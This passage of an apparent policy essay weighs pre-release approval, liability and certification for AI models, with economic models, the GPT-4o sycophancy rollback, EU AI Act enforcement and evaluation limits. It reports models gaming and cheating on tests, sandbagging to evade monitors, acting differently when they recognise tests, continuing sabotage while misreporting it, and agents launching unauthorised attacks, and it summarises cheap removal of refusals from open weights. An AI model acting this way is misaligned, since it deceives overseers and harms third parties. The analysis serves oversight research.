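compared with 8 for immediate general release. But if a single criminal among the early users could cause the full harm of 100, the plan would be worth −0.55. The developer can reduce that risk by admitting only vetted users, but then it learns little about what criminals would do with the model. Staged release works best for faults that show up in ordinary use.

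### Approval, withdrawal and liability as evidence arrives

In these examples, the truth emerges all at once. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani, 2018) analyses the more realistic case in which evidence arrives gradually, and compares approval, withdrawal and liability.

They assume that a product is either good or bad for society and that nobody knows which. Before release, the company pays for tests, which produce noisy evidence. After release, use of the product provides more evidence, perhaps at a different rate, at no extra cost to the company. However, society loses a little for every day that a bad product stays on sale. Everyone sees the same evidence. Withdrawing the product costs nothing, can't be reversed, and stops the harm.

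The best policy for society sets three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. Suppose they are 30, 60 and 90 per cent. The company should keep testing until the probability rises to 90 per cent, when it should release the product, or falls to 30 per cent, when it should abandon it. After release, it should withdraw the product if the probability falls to 60 per cent. A product at 70 per cent should therefore stay in testing if it is unreleased, but stay on sale if it has been released.

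Companies wouldn't follow this policy voluntarily. In the analysis, the company earns the same amount from a good product as from a bad one, so without rules it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. Society may also gain more from a good product than the company earns, and the best mix of rules depends on the size of this extra benefit.

If the company receives all the benefit of a release, strict liability for the full harm is enough to make it test, release and withdraw exactly as is best for society. If some of the benefit goes to others, full liability makes the company too quick to give up on testing and to withdraw, because it pays for all the harm but doesn't receive all the benefit. The best level of damages is then below the full harm.

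A regulator with the power to order withdrawal can remove a bad product at the same point as liability would, but this costs the company less because it never pays for the harm. The company therefore has more reason to keep testing a doubtful product. If testing is cheap, the company also releases the product earlier than it would under liability.

A regulator that can use approval, withdrawal and liability should combine all three when the outside benefit is small, with some liability to discourage companies from spending too long on poor prospects. When the outside benefit is large enough, the regulator should drop liability and be more lenient about approval and withdrawal, so that companies don't abandon valuable products. Henry and colleagues cite coronavirus vaccines, which governments approved quickly while protecting some manufacturers from lawsuits.

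General-purpose models, especially open-weight ones, probably have large outside benefits. Taken literally, the analysis would favour lenient approval and no liability for them. But it assumes that harm builds up gradually and that withdrawal stops it. In a variant that Henry and colleagues sketch, the harm comes as a sudden event. Liability then doesn't lead the company to withdraw the product, because the damage is already done, so the regulator has to order the withdrawal. If the event were a catastrophe, that order would also come too late.

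The analysis also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that real regulators may lack expertise or serve the industry's interests. If governments could freely subsidise testing, they would have less reason to encourage it by being lenient.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Closed models come fairly close to meeting the assumption that a release is easy to withdraw. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

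Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Another month of the same tests would probably have taught it little. The user trial also failed to reveal the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

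The fault might also have been found before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section against such behaviour. An outside examiner could have asked for a test for it, or taken the testers' unease more seriously. OpenAI has since promised to add such a test and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

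The rollback was quick because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, had an earlier version ready and could see the fault in users' conversations. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days of bad advice could still reach many people. Restoring the old model couldn't reverse anything users had done on the new one's advice. Secret misuse, such as a gang using the model to search for security holes, might have gone unnoticed for much longer than a weekend.

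### Published weights

A developer can't limit the loss from an open-weight model by withdrawing it. In the two-period example, if waiting reveals whether a model is harmful, a closed model whose withdrawal limits the loss to 20 is worth releasing immediately if the chance of harm is below 33 per cent. For an open-weight model with permanent harm of 100, the threshold is 9.1 per cent. It may therefore be worth releasing the same model immediately on a company's servers but not as a download.

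Safeguards could narrow this gap if they lasted after a model's weights were published, but people can usually remove a model's refusals. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model to stop refusing harmful requests. The retrained model refused about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two standard tests and kept its general abilities. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that they could switch off refusals in 13 open chat models by removing one pattern from their internal activity, without retraining them.

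Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model seems to work better than teaching it to refuse. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported filtering text about biological threats out of models' training data. The models then resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Hacking knowledge would also be harder to filter out, because hacking skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

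A developer can still stage the release of an open-weight model. In 2019, OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, from the smallest in February to the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between. A developer today could first offer the model on its own servers and publish the weights later. That would expose many ordinary faults, but it wouldn't show what people could do with the model once they had removed its refusals. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find this out by training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that this version stayed below its own threshold for high risk. An approval authority could require the same test and have its own staff repeat it.

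### Duties and withdrawal in Europe

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, relies on duties and later withdrawal rather than requiring official permission to release a general-purpose model. All developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

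A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to report to the European Commission's AI Office on the risks of each advanced model, generally by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code but Meta didn't, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

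The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval and can release the model without waiting for the result. In September, after the break-ins by AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

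The Commission's first formal step, in late August, was much milder. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also asked more than 30 companies why they hadn't published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

A regime of this kind works only if officials learn about problems quickly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office now has an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and a separate one for companies that build products on someone else's model (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

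Developers may also have little reason to look for harms that could lead to fines. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can act only after a product reaches the market and a company that decides beforehand how much to spend on investigating the product's harms. When fines and bans are set at the levels that lead the regulator to the best decisions after release, the company investigates nothing. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm can only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, evidence might save the company from a ban, but the fine would take all its profit.

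The EU partly avoids this problem by making risk assessment compulsory for the most advanced models. But a company can still carry out the assessment half-heartedly, so the AI Office needs to check its quality. Figueroa and colleagues also have in mind products that are hard to modify, whereas the developer of a closed AI model can often repair a fault it finds early.

Withdrawal is least effective for open-weight models. The Commission can order a developer to stop offering one in Europe, but a gang elsewhere that has a copy can still use it to attack a European hospital. The rules for modified models leave another gap. Under guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Hacker and Holweg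 would also consider whether the modification creates or increases a risk, which makes more sense than looking at computing power alone.

### The harm that delay does

Delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would help doctors diagnose a disease earlier, some patients may die while an authority studies the model. If a model is good at finding security holes, a hospital needs it to find and repair the holes in its own systems before a gang finds them. In the first row of the example, waiting was better than immediate release by only 1, so if the delay caused more than 1 in additional expected harm, immediate release would be better.

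Delaying a model can cause irreversible harm, as can releasing one. Supporters of delay sometimes reply that an authority can end a delay at any time, whereas nobody can recall published weights. But ending a delay doesn't undo the death of a patient whom the model could have saved. Irreversibility alone is therefore not a reason to favour delay. The authority has to compare the size and probability of the harms on each side and consider what it would learn by waiting.

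How withholding a model affects defenders depends largely on what attackers already have. If a gang can use an equally capable model from another developer, withholding the new one mainly hurts a hospital the gang might attack. If no comparable model exists, withholding the new one from everyone leaves the hospital and the gang roughly where they were. General release might then help the gang first, because finding a security flaw can be quicker than installing a fix on every computer.

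A better reply to the counterargument is that defenders can get early access, as trusted partners do under the American framework. This reduces the harm from delay without giving every criminal the model. But small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software may not get on the list, and they often need the most help. Officials can also end early access overnight, as they did when they suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't face that risk, so the permanence of publication has benefits as well as dangers.

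An authority may also delay for bad reasons. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, shows that regulators who expect to be judged in hindsight limit or postpone approvals even when they aren't waiting for new information. Such a delay has no option value. To prevent it, a law could require the authority to state which test or repair it is waiting for and when it expects the result, and to decide by that date.

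## What developers, regulators and users know

An authority that delays a release for testing gains only what it can learn from the test. Some of the information it wants is already in the developer's files, and a law can require the developer to hand those over. Users know even less than the authority, and few could interpret the files if they had them. Disclosure can't provide all the missing information, because nobody, including the developer, knows everything a new model can do.

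### What developers know and regulators don't

A company's staff have usually tested and used a model for weeks or months before its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes what the company learned this way about the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In tests, the model broke out of a web browser's security sandbox and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level on its own scale of cyber risk. Officials without access to the model would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

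A law can respond to the developer's better knowledge by moving the information to the regulator or by leaving the decision with the developer. Under pre-release approval, a developer that wants permission has to disclose what it knows. Under liability, the developer decides whether to release the model and pays for its mistakes, which is why Shavell treats a company's better knowledge as a reason to prefer liability. Supporters of either approach can therefore cite the developer's knowledge in their favor. Liability is simpler if the developer will actually have to pay. Approval is better for risks where the developer couldn't pay for a disaster or expects that victims will never trace the harm to it, because it then has little reason to act on what it knows.

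Approval works only if officials see all the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators follow clinical trials at about the same time as the company does. The company must register its drug before testing it on people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part, so the company would struggle to hide a trial. An AI developer can test a model on its own servers without anyone else knowing. Officials might see only some of the tests, or see the original model but not a modified version.

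Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models. If a developer can run it three times and file only the best result, the share caught falls to 51 per cent, assuming the results are independent. An approval law should therefore require either that developers register important tests in advance or that officials run their own.

Certification does less to close this gap. The certifier sees only what its contract entitles it to, and the regulator may learn only that the model passed. A law could instead require developers to disclose their results to officials without giving them the power to block a release. This would be cheaper than full approval, but companies have less reason to be thorough when nothing they want depends on it, as the unfinished follow-up studies of approved drugs suggest.

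### Why users need a signal

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how buyers' ignorance can drive good products off the market. In its main example, sellers of used cars know which ones are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the remaining cars falls, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars decide not to sell.

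The same could happen with AI models. Suppose half the models on the market are safe. A hospital would pay 100 for a safe model and 20 for an unsafe one, but it can't tell them apart, so it offers 60. If supplying a safe model costs 70, careful developers leave the market. The hospital then expects every model to be unsafe and offers only 20.

Certification can prevent this if the certifier rejects enough unsafe models. Suppose it passes 95 per cent of safe models and rejects 80 per cent of unsafe ones. A certified model is then worth about 86 to the hospital on average, and careful developers can stay in business. If the certifier rejects only 40 per cent of unsafe models, the average value falls to 69, and careful developers lose money again.

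Akerlof also discusses how sellers can reassure buyers with guarantees and brand names. Liability works like a guarantee, because a developer that must compensate a hospital has less to gain from selling it an unsafe model. A well-known developer also has a reputation to lose. Certificates are therefore most useful for models from unfamiliar developers, and for faults that users can't discover themselves. For example, a hospital can learn within weeks whether a model summarizes medical records well, but it can't easily learn whether the model would reveal those records to a skilled attacker.

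Approval also helps users, because they can assume that every model on the market has met a minimum standard. But a single yes-or-no decision can't show that a model is good enough for drafting letters and too unreliable for a clinic. Certifiers can issue different certificates for different uses, so certification is more useful here, at least when the user is the one who would suffer from a bad choice. Safety certificates don't influence users who want a model to harm others, such as a gang planning to attack a hospital.

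### What nobody knows yet

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, often before release. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on). AISI, which was set up to look for such behaviour, described it as new.

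Disclosure rules cannot reveal capabilities that nobody has discovered yet. People learn what a new model can do by experimenting with it or using it, and the regimes differ mainly in when people learn this and who pays for it. An approval authority can require experiments before release. Under voluntary certification, developers pay for experiments if customers or insurers value the results. Liability by itself requires no experiments, though a developer that fears damages may run some, and courts learn from harm that has already happened.

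This gap favours approval only if experiments before release are informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI added this warning six days after the release.

### How much a passed test reveals

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and a test passes 95 per cent of the safe ones. How much officials learn from a pass depends on the catch rate, the share of dangerous models that fail the test.

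| Catch rate | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 40% | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

More generally, if d is the share of models that are dangerous, c is the catch rate and s is the share of safe models that pass, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is

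d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)s].

The weaker test, which catches 40 per cent of dangerous models, removes only about a third of the original risk. In the earlier example with a possible loss of $400 billion, the risk limit for approval was 2.4 per cent. A model that passes the better test falls just within that limit, while one that passes the weaker test has nearly three times the acceptable risk.

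A failure is more informative than a pass. If the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, 80 dangerous models and 45 safe ones fail, so a model that fails is 64 per cent likely to be dangerous. If the test catches only 40 per cent, a model that fails is still 47 per cent likely to be dangerous.

A second test helps only if it catches dangerous models that the first one misses. Two independent tests that each catch 40 per cent of dangerous models together catch 64 per cent, which lowers the chance that a model passing both is dangerous to 4.2 per cent.

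Officials also don't know what share of dangerous models their test catches, because they can count the models that fail but can't identify the dangerous ones that passed until those do harm. An authority that believes its test catches 80 per cent when it catches 40 will underestimate the remaining risk by almost two-thirds.

### Why tests miss dangerous models

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better in tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

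These scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they notice one unprompted or whether they then act differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites more direct evidence from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation. The model behaved deceptively more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. Nobody has measured what share of dangerous models behave well because they recognise a test, but if it were half, a test that would otherwise catch 80 per cent of them would catch only 40 per cent.

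More realistic tests help somewhat. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI reported that models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks in its improved test environment from real use. When asked, though, they could still recognise the tests for misbehaviour because the tasks revealed their purpose. The problem extends beyond the leading companies' closed models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

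A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection in tests where the company pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra does this without being pushed, and in the company's other tests, the model behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the result means officials can't rely on a developer's monitoring to show that a low score is genuine.

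Many tests also stop too early. Testers usually cap the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can generate as it works on a long task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how long a hacking task the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. The length was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. One simulated attack on a company's network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have wrongly concluded that no model could.

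AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the company Irregular, had already recommended large computing budgets for recent models. But on a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

When a model cheats on tests, its results are harder to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

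If a law required approval for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval would depend on how the tester counted cheating. Counting it as success exaggerates the model's ability and can lead a regulator to wrongly refuse approval. Counting it as failure can hide a real ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task without cheating. METR still judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, but based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and on scores OpenAI supplied.

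GPT-5.6 Sol isn't unusual in this respect. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews the records by hand and believes that cheating hasn't inflated its published results, but testers often lack the time for such reviews just before a release. Asking the models about their behaviour can't replace the reviews, because the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

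Some tests are faulty. AISI once set up a cyber test incorrectly, so no model could solve it. The model under test tried to reach AISI's testing systems, which triggered a security alert. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had configured the test wrongly. A similar fault in a test of dangerous abilities could lead a regulator to approve or refuse a model based on incorrect results.

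### What outside testers have found

Despite these problems, tests by outsiders have shown large gains in models' abilities. AISI found that models progressed from completing apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to completing some expert-level ones in 2025. They also came to outperform people with doctorates at solving practical problems in biology and chemistry laboratories. Without test results, a regulator would have had to infer these changes from the companies' announcements.

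Tests can also distinguish between models released around the same time. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts.

Those two successes prove that the model can carry out the attack, though ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. Ten failures would have proved much less, because a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Outside testing is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

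Tests of a model's behaviour are harder to interpret than tests of its abilities. For *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, AISI put four Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, through 297 scenarios and found no spontaneous sabotage. It then gave each model a task in which an earlier AI had begun sabotaging the work. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that the earlier AI had reasoned about openly, it presented its work misleadingly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for the older models.

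This gave Anthropic specific behaviour to investigate, which a pass result alone would not have done. But all four models could recognise AISI's scenarios as tests when asked, so the lack of spontaneous sabotage is weak evidence about how they behave in real use.

Outside testers can also reach different conclusions from the developer. When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Twenty-five days later, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings could be right, because the tests were different and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one situation. A regulator that had seen only OpenAI's tests would have missed this exception, and the public learned of it only after the release.

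### Access, staff and computing power

Developers have far more of what a tester needs than regulators or users do, including the weights, the training data, records of internal incidents and as much time with the model as they choose. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where salaries are much higher.

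Public institutes depend on what developers agree to share. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. AISI has similar partnerships, but its access varies. It couldn't see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking shortly before launch, and AISI couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the new safeguards worked.

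AISI, a leading public institute, had only just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, when several companies were already releasing advanced models. Even a much larger staff would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and the models' own behaviour, often for several releases within a few weeks.

Private testers can get excellent access if a developer wants to provide it. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and information about internal incidents. In return, OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It therefore warns the public not to treat its work as formal oversight. Hatheway notes that METR also gets free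 computing from developers, so it relies on them for more than permission to test. A certifier that charges developers a fee would have a further conflict of interest.

A shortage of computing power is probably the easiest for a government to fix. AISI's cyber suite has 95 tasks. Ten attempts at each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 47.5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $475,000, which is little for a government but a lot for a small certifier. The cost will rise as models take on longer tasks. AISI estimates that a task that would take a person a week can require billions of tokens.

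METR argues that outsiders can't check whether a model has merely learned to evade its developer's monitoring unless they have deep access to the company's internal systems. A law requiring approval or certification could compel the developer to grant that access. Under voluntary certification, the developer can refuse.

### Weak tests under either regime

A weak test does as much damage when an official uses it as when a certifier does. If it catches 40 per cent of dangerous models, 60 of the 1,000 models in the earlier example are dangerous and pass. An approval authority could refuse every model, but that would block the 855 safe models that passed as well as the 60 dangerous ones. If it approved every model that passed, the public would greatly overestimate how much safer officials had made the models. If the tests are classified, as the American ones are, outside researchers can't discover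 that a test is weak.

Certifiers would let through the same 60 models. If a certificate also protected developers from lawsuits, people harmed by those models would lose their compensation too. Weak tests affect strict liability least, because a court can order compensation without deciding whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. They affect negligence more, because a court may find that a developer took reasonable care by running the industry's usual tests, even if those tests miss most dangerous models.

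Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told AP in December 2026 that more powerful models are harder to oversee, so the problem may get worse. Some proposals in Congress would require independent evaluation to continue after release. Testers could then re-examine a model when they have better methods or when people find new uses for it, which is more valuable than repeating the same weak test before release.

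Public money for better tests would help under both regimes. Raising the share of dangerous models caught from 40 to 80 per cent would stop another 40 in every 1,000 models tested, whether officials or private certifiers ran the tests.

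## User autonomy and risk to other people

Even an authority with perfect tests would have to decide whether an adult who understands a model's dangers may use it anyway. On the same question about medicines, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) that patients have a right to buy and use drugs without a regulator's approval or a doctor's prescription. She thinks officials may certify drugs and warn people about them, but may not withhold them from competent adults. In effect, she defends voluntary certification on the basis of users' rights.

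### Flanigan's argument

Flanigan starts from informed consent. A competent patient may refuse an operation that would save her life, and her doctor must accept the decision. Doctors used to have far more power over patients. Flanigan's essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a published debate about her views, cites a 1960s study in which almost 90 per cent of cancer specialists said they routinely hid the diagnosis from patients. Governments also let people take other deadly risks, such as climbing cliffs without ropes and working on fishing boats. Flanigan thinks that patients who may refuse a lifesaving drug should also be allowed to take one that might kill them.

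Rewritten for any product, her argument has five premises:

1. A competent adult has a right to take risks with their own body and life, even foolish ones.
2. The adult can learn enough about the risk to consent to it.
3. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the adult's values, which officials know less about than the adult does.
4. The risk falls on the person who chose it.
5. Forbidding a company to supply the product violates the user's right as much as forbidding its use.

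If all five are true, the state should certify and inform but not forbid. Flanigan supports the last premise with the example of abortion. A law against providing abortions restricts a woman's right to have one, even if she faces no penalty herself. Flanigan also argues that approval causes deaths by delaying good drugs and discouraging companies from developing them. She points out that nobody consents to these dangers of regulation, though people can consent to the risks of a drug.

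### Applying it to general-purpose models

The case for a right to take risks with oneself is strongest for intimate decisions, such as a dying patient's choice to try an untested drug. Some uses of a general-purpose model are nearly as intimate, such as asking about a lump or a failing marriage. But a company that wants a model to process its invoices has only a commercial interest at stake. Because pre-release approval applies to the whole model, it covers both the uses this right protects and those it doesn't.

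The premise about suppliers applies well to AI models. Hardly anyone can train an advanced model, so barring a developer from releasing one also stops everyone else from using it. Users lose much less if they can choose a similar model from another company.

Flanigan is also right that acceptable risk is a question of values. A novelist may want a model that invents things freely, while a clinic wants one that almost never does. An authority can take users' preferences into account without giving up its veto. Alison Bateman-House, a bioethicist who replied to Flanigan, describes how the FDA approved a weight-loss implant in 2015 although its trial had missed its target. The agency had surveyed obese patients and found that they would accept the risks for the weight loss the implant offered. Even with such a survey, though, the authority still makes one decision for everybody.

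Suppose a companion chatbot would benefit 900 of every 1,000 adults by 10 units each and harm the other 100 by 120 units each. If everyone used it, the total harm of 12,000 would exceed the total benefit of 9,000, so an authority should refuse it. If each adult instead chooses whether to use it, and 80 per cent of each group guess correctly which group they belong to, 720 people gain a total of 7,200 and 20 people suffer a total harm of 2,400. Free choice does better than refusal as long as people guess correctly more than about 57 per cent of the time. Most people know their own tastes well enough for that, but someone who is prone to psychosis may not know it.

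The premise about information is weaker. In Cato Unbound's *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017), Craig Klugman objects that people know the risks of a drug only because companies must test it on thousands of patients. He expects that if the tests were optional, companies would do fewer of them and patients would have little information on which to base their consent. Even the developer of an AI model may not know its risks.

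Still, people can consent to an unknown risk if someone tells them honestly that it is unknown, as healthy volunteers do in early drug trials. A harder problem for AI is that a model can influence the judgement on which consent depends. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for instance, encouraged impulsive actions. A model can also persuade people to keep using it, which a drug can't do, although it may cloud their judgement.

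### Users who can't judge the risk

Bateman-House argues that informed consent often fails even in a doctor's office, because appointments are short and many patients don't understand what the doctor tells them. She thinks leaving these patients to choose drugs alone would amount to abandoning them. Klugman adds that drug companies' marketing sways even doctors, so ordinary buyers have little chance of resisting it. Few people who click through a chatbot's terms of service are likely to be better informed about it than those patients are about their drugs.

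Flanigan answers that patients who trust regulators to keep them safe may stop informing themselves, so their ignorance may partly result from regulation. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, in his review of *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, describes this as learned helplessness. This effect can't explain why Americans know so little about the risks of chatbots, since no American agency has had to approve chatbots. But official approval might make users even less careful.

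Some users aren't competent adults. The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine concern boys of 14 and 16, and Flanigan doesn't claim that children have a right to self-medicate. She would let pharmacists keep some drugs behind the counter and check that a buyer is able to decide. She would also let addicts sign up for a register that restricts what they can buy.

A developer of a closed model could do something similar by checking ages or letting users set limits for themselves. It is better placed than a pharmacist in one respect, because it can notice over weeks of conversation that a user is becoming suicidal, while a pharmacist sees a customer for a minute. But this requires the developer to monitor very private conversations, which many competent adults would resent. When an open-weight model runs on someone's own computer, no one is in the pharmacist's position to check on the user.

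A more radical objection is that competent adults also choose badly. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), begins by observing that Americans eat too much, borrow too much and save too little, despite almost daily warnings about all three. She concludes that people are "intractably irrational" (quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book). If warnings don't work, a government may sometimes have to forbid the harmful choice.

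The review *Against autonomy* (2014) explains that Conly would let the government interfere only with the means people use, so that they achieve the goals they already have. First Things' *Justifying Paternalism* summarises a review by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who notes that Conly would judge each measure by its costs and benefits, even when the person who chooses is the only one at risk.

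Conly's argument works for cigarettes because nearly all smokers want to stay healthy. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because users have thousands of different goals and the model helps with most of them. The argument could justify a rule against a particular feature, such as a design that keeps lonely people talking long after they meant to stop. It gives little reason to withhold the entire model, since that would also deny other users help with tasks such as their tax returns.

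### Antibiotics, cold remedies and hacking

The argument for free access to AI models is weakest where it assumes that the risk falls on the person who chose it. According to Anomaly, Flanigan herself would regulate antibiotics and vaccines. A patient who takes antibiotics carelessly helps resistant bacteria spread, which can kill people who never agreed to the risk. Flanigan accepts regulation if people would otherwise predictably do serious harm to others without their consent.

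Some risks from AI closely resemble antibiotic resistance. A programmer who accepts a model's code without checking it may add a security hole to software that thousands of other people use. Each programmer saves time and does little harm, but the holes accumulate. Better information wouldn't necessarily change this behaviour, because the programmer knows other people will bear most of the risk.

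Deliberate hacking is more like the misuse of Sudafed, a cold remedy that Bateman-House discusses. Most people bought it for a blocked nose, but some used it to make methamphetamine. American states moved it behind the counter and limited how much each customer could buy, rather than banning it. Flanigan likewise accepts that pharmacists could track sales of drugs that criminals might use. The developer of a closed model could similarly offer ordinary programming help to everyone and check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model to search for security holes.

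No such check is possible once a developer publishes a model's weights. Flanigan's principles therefore allow a stricter rule for open-weight models with dangerous abilities, even though these models give users the most freedom.

AI agents can also harm outsiders even when their user means well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI intended them to. Anomaly compares the spread of disease to firing bullets into the air in central London. The comparison also fits a badly contained agent, because the person who starts it can accept the risk for themselves but not for other people.

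### Official permission to speak

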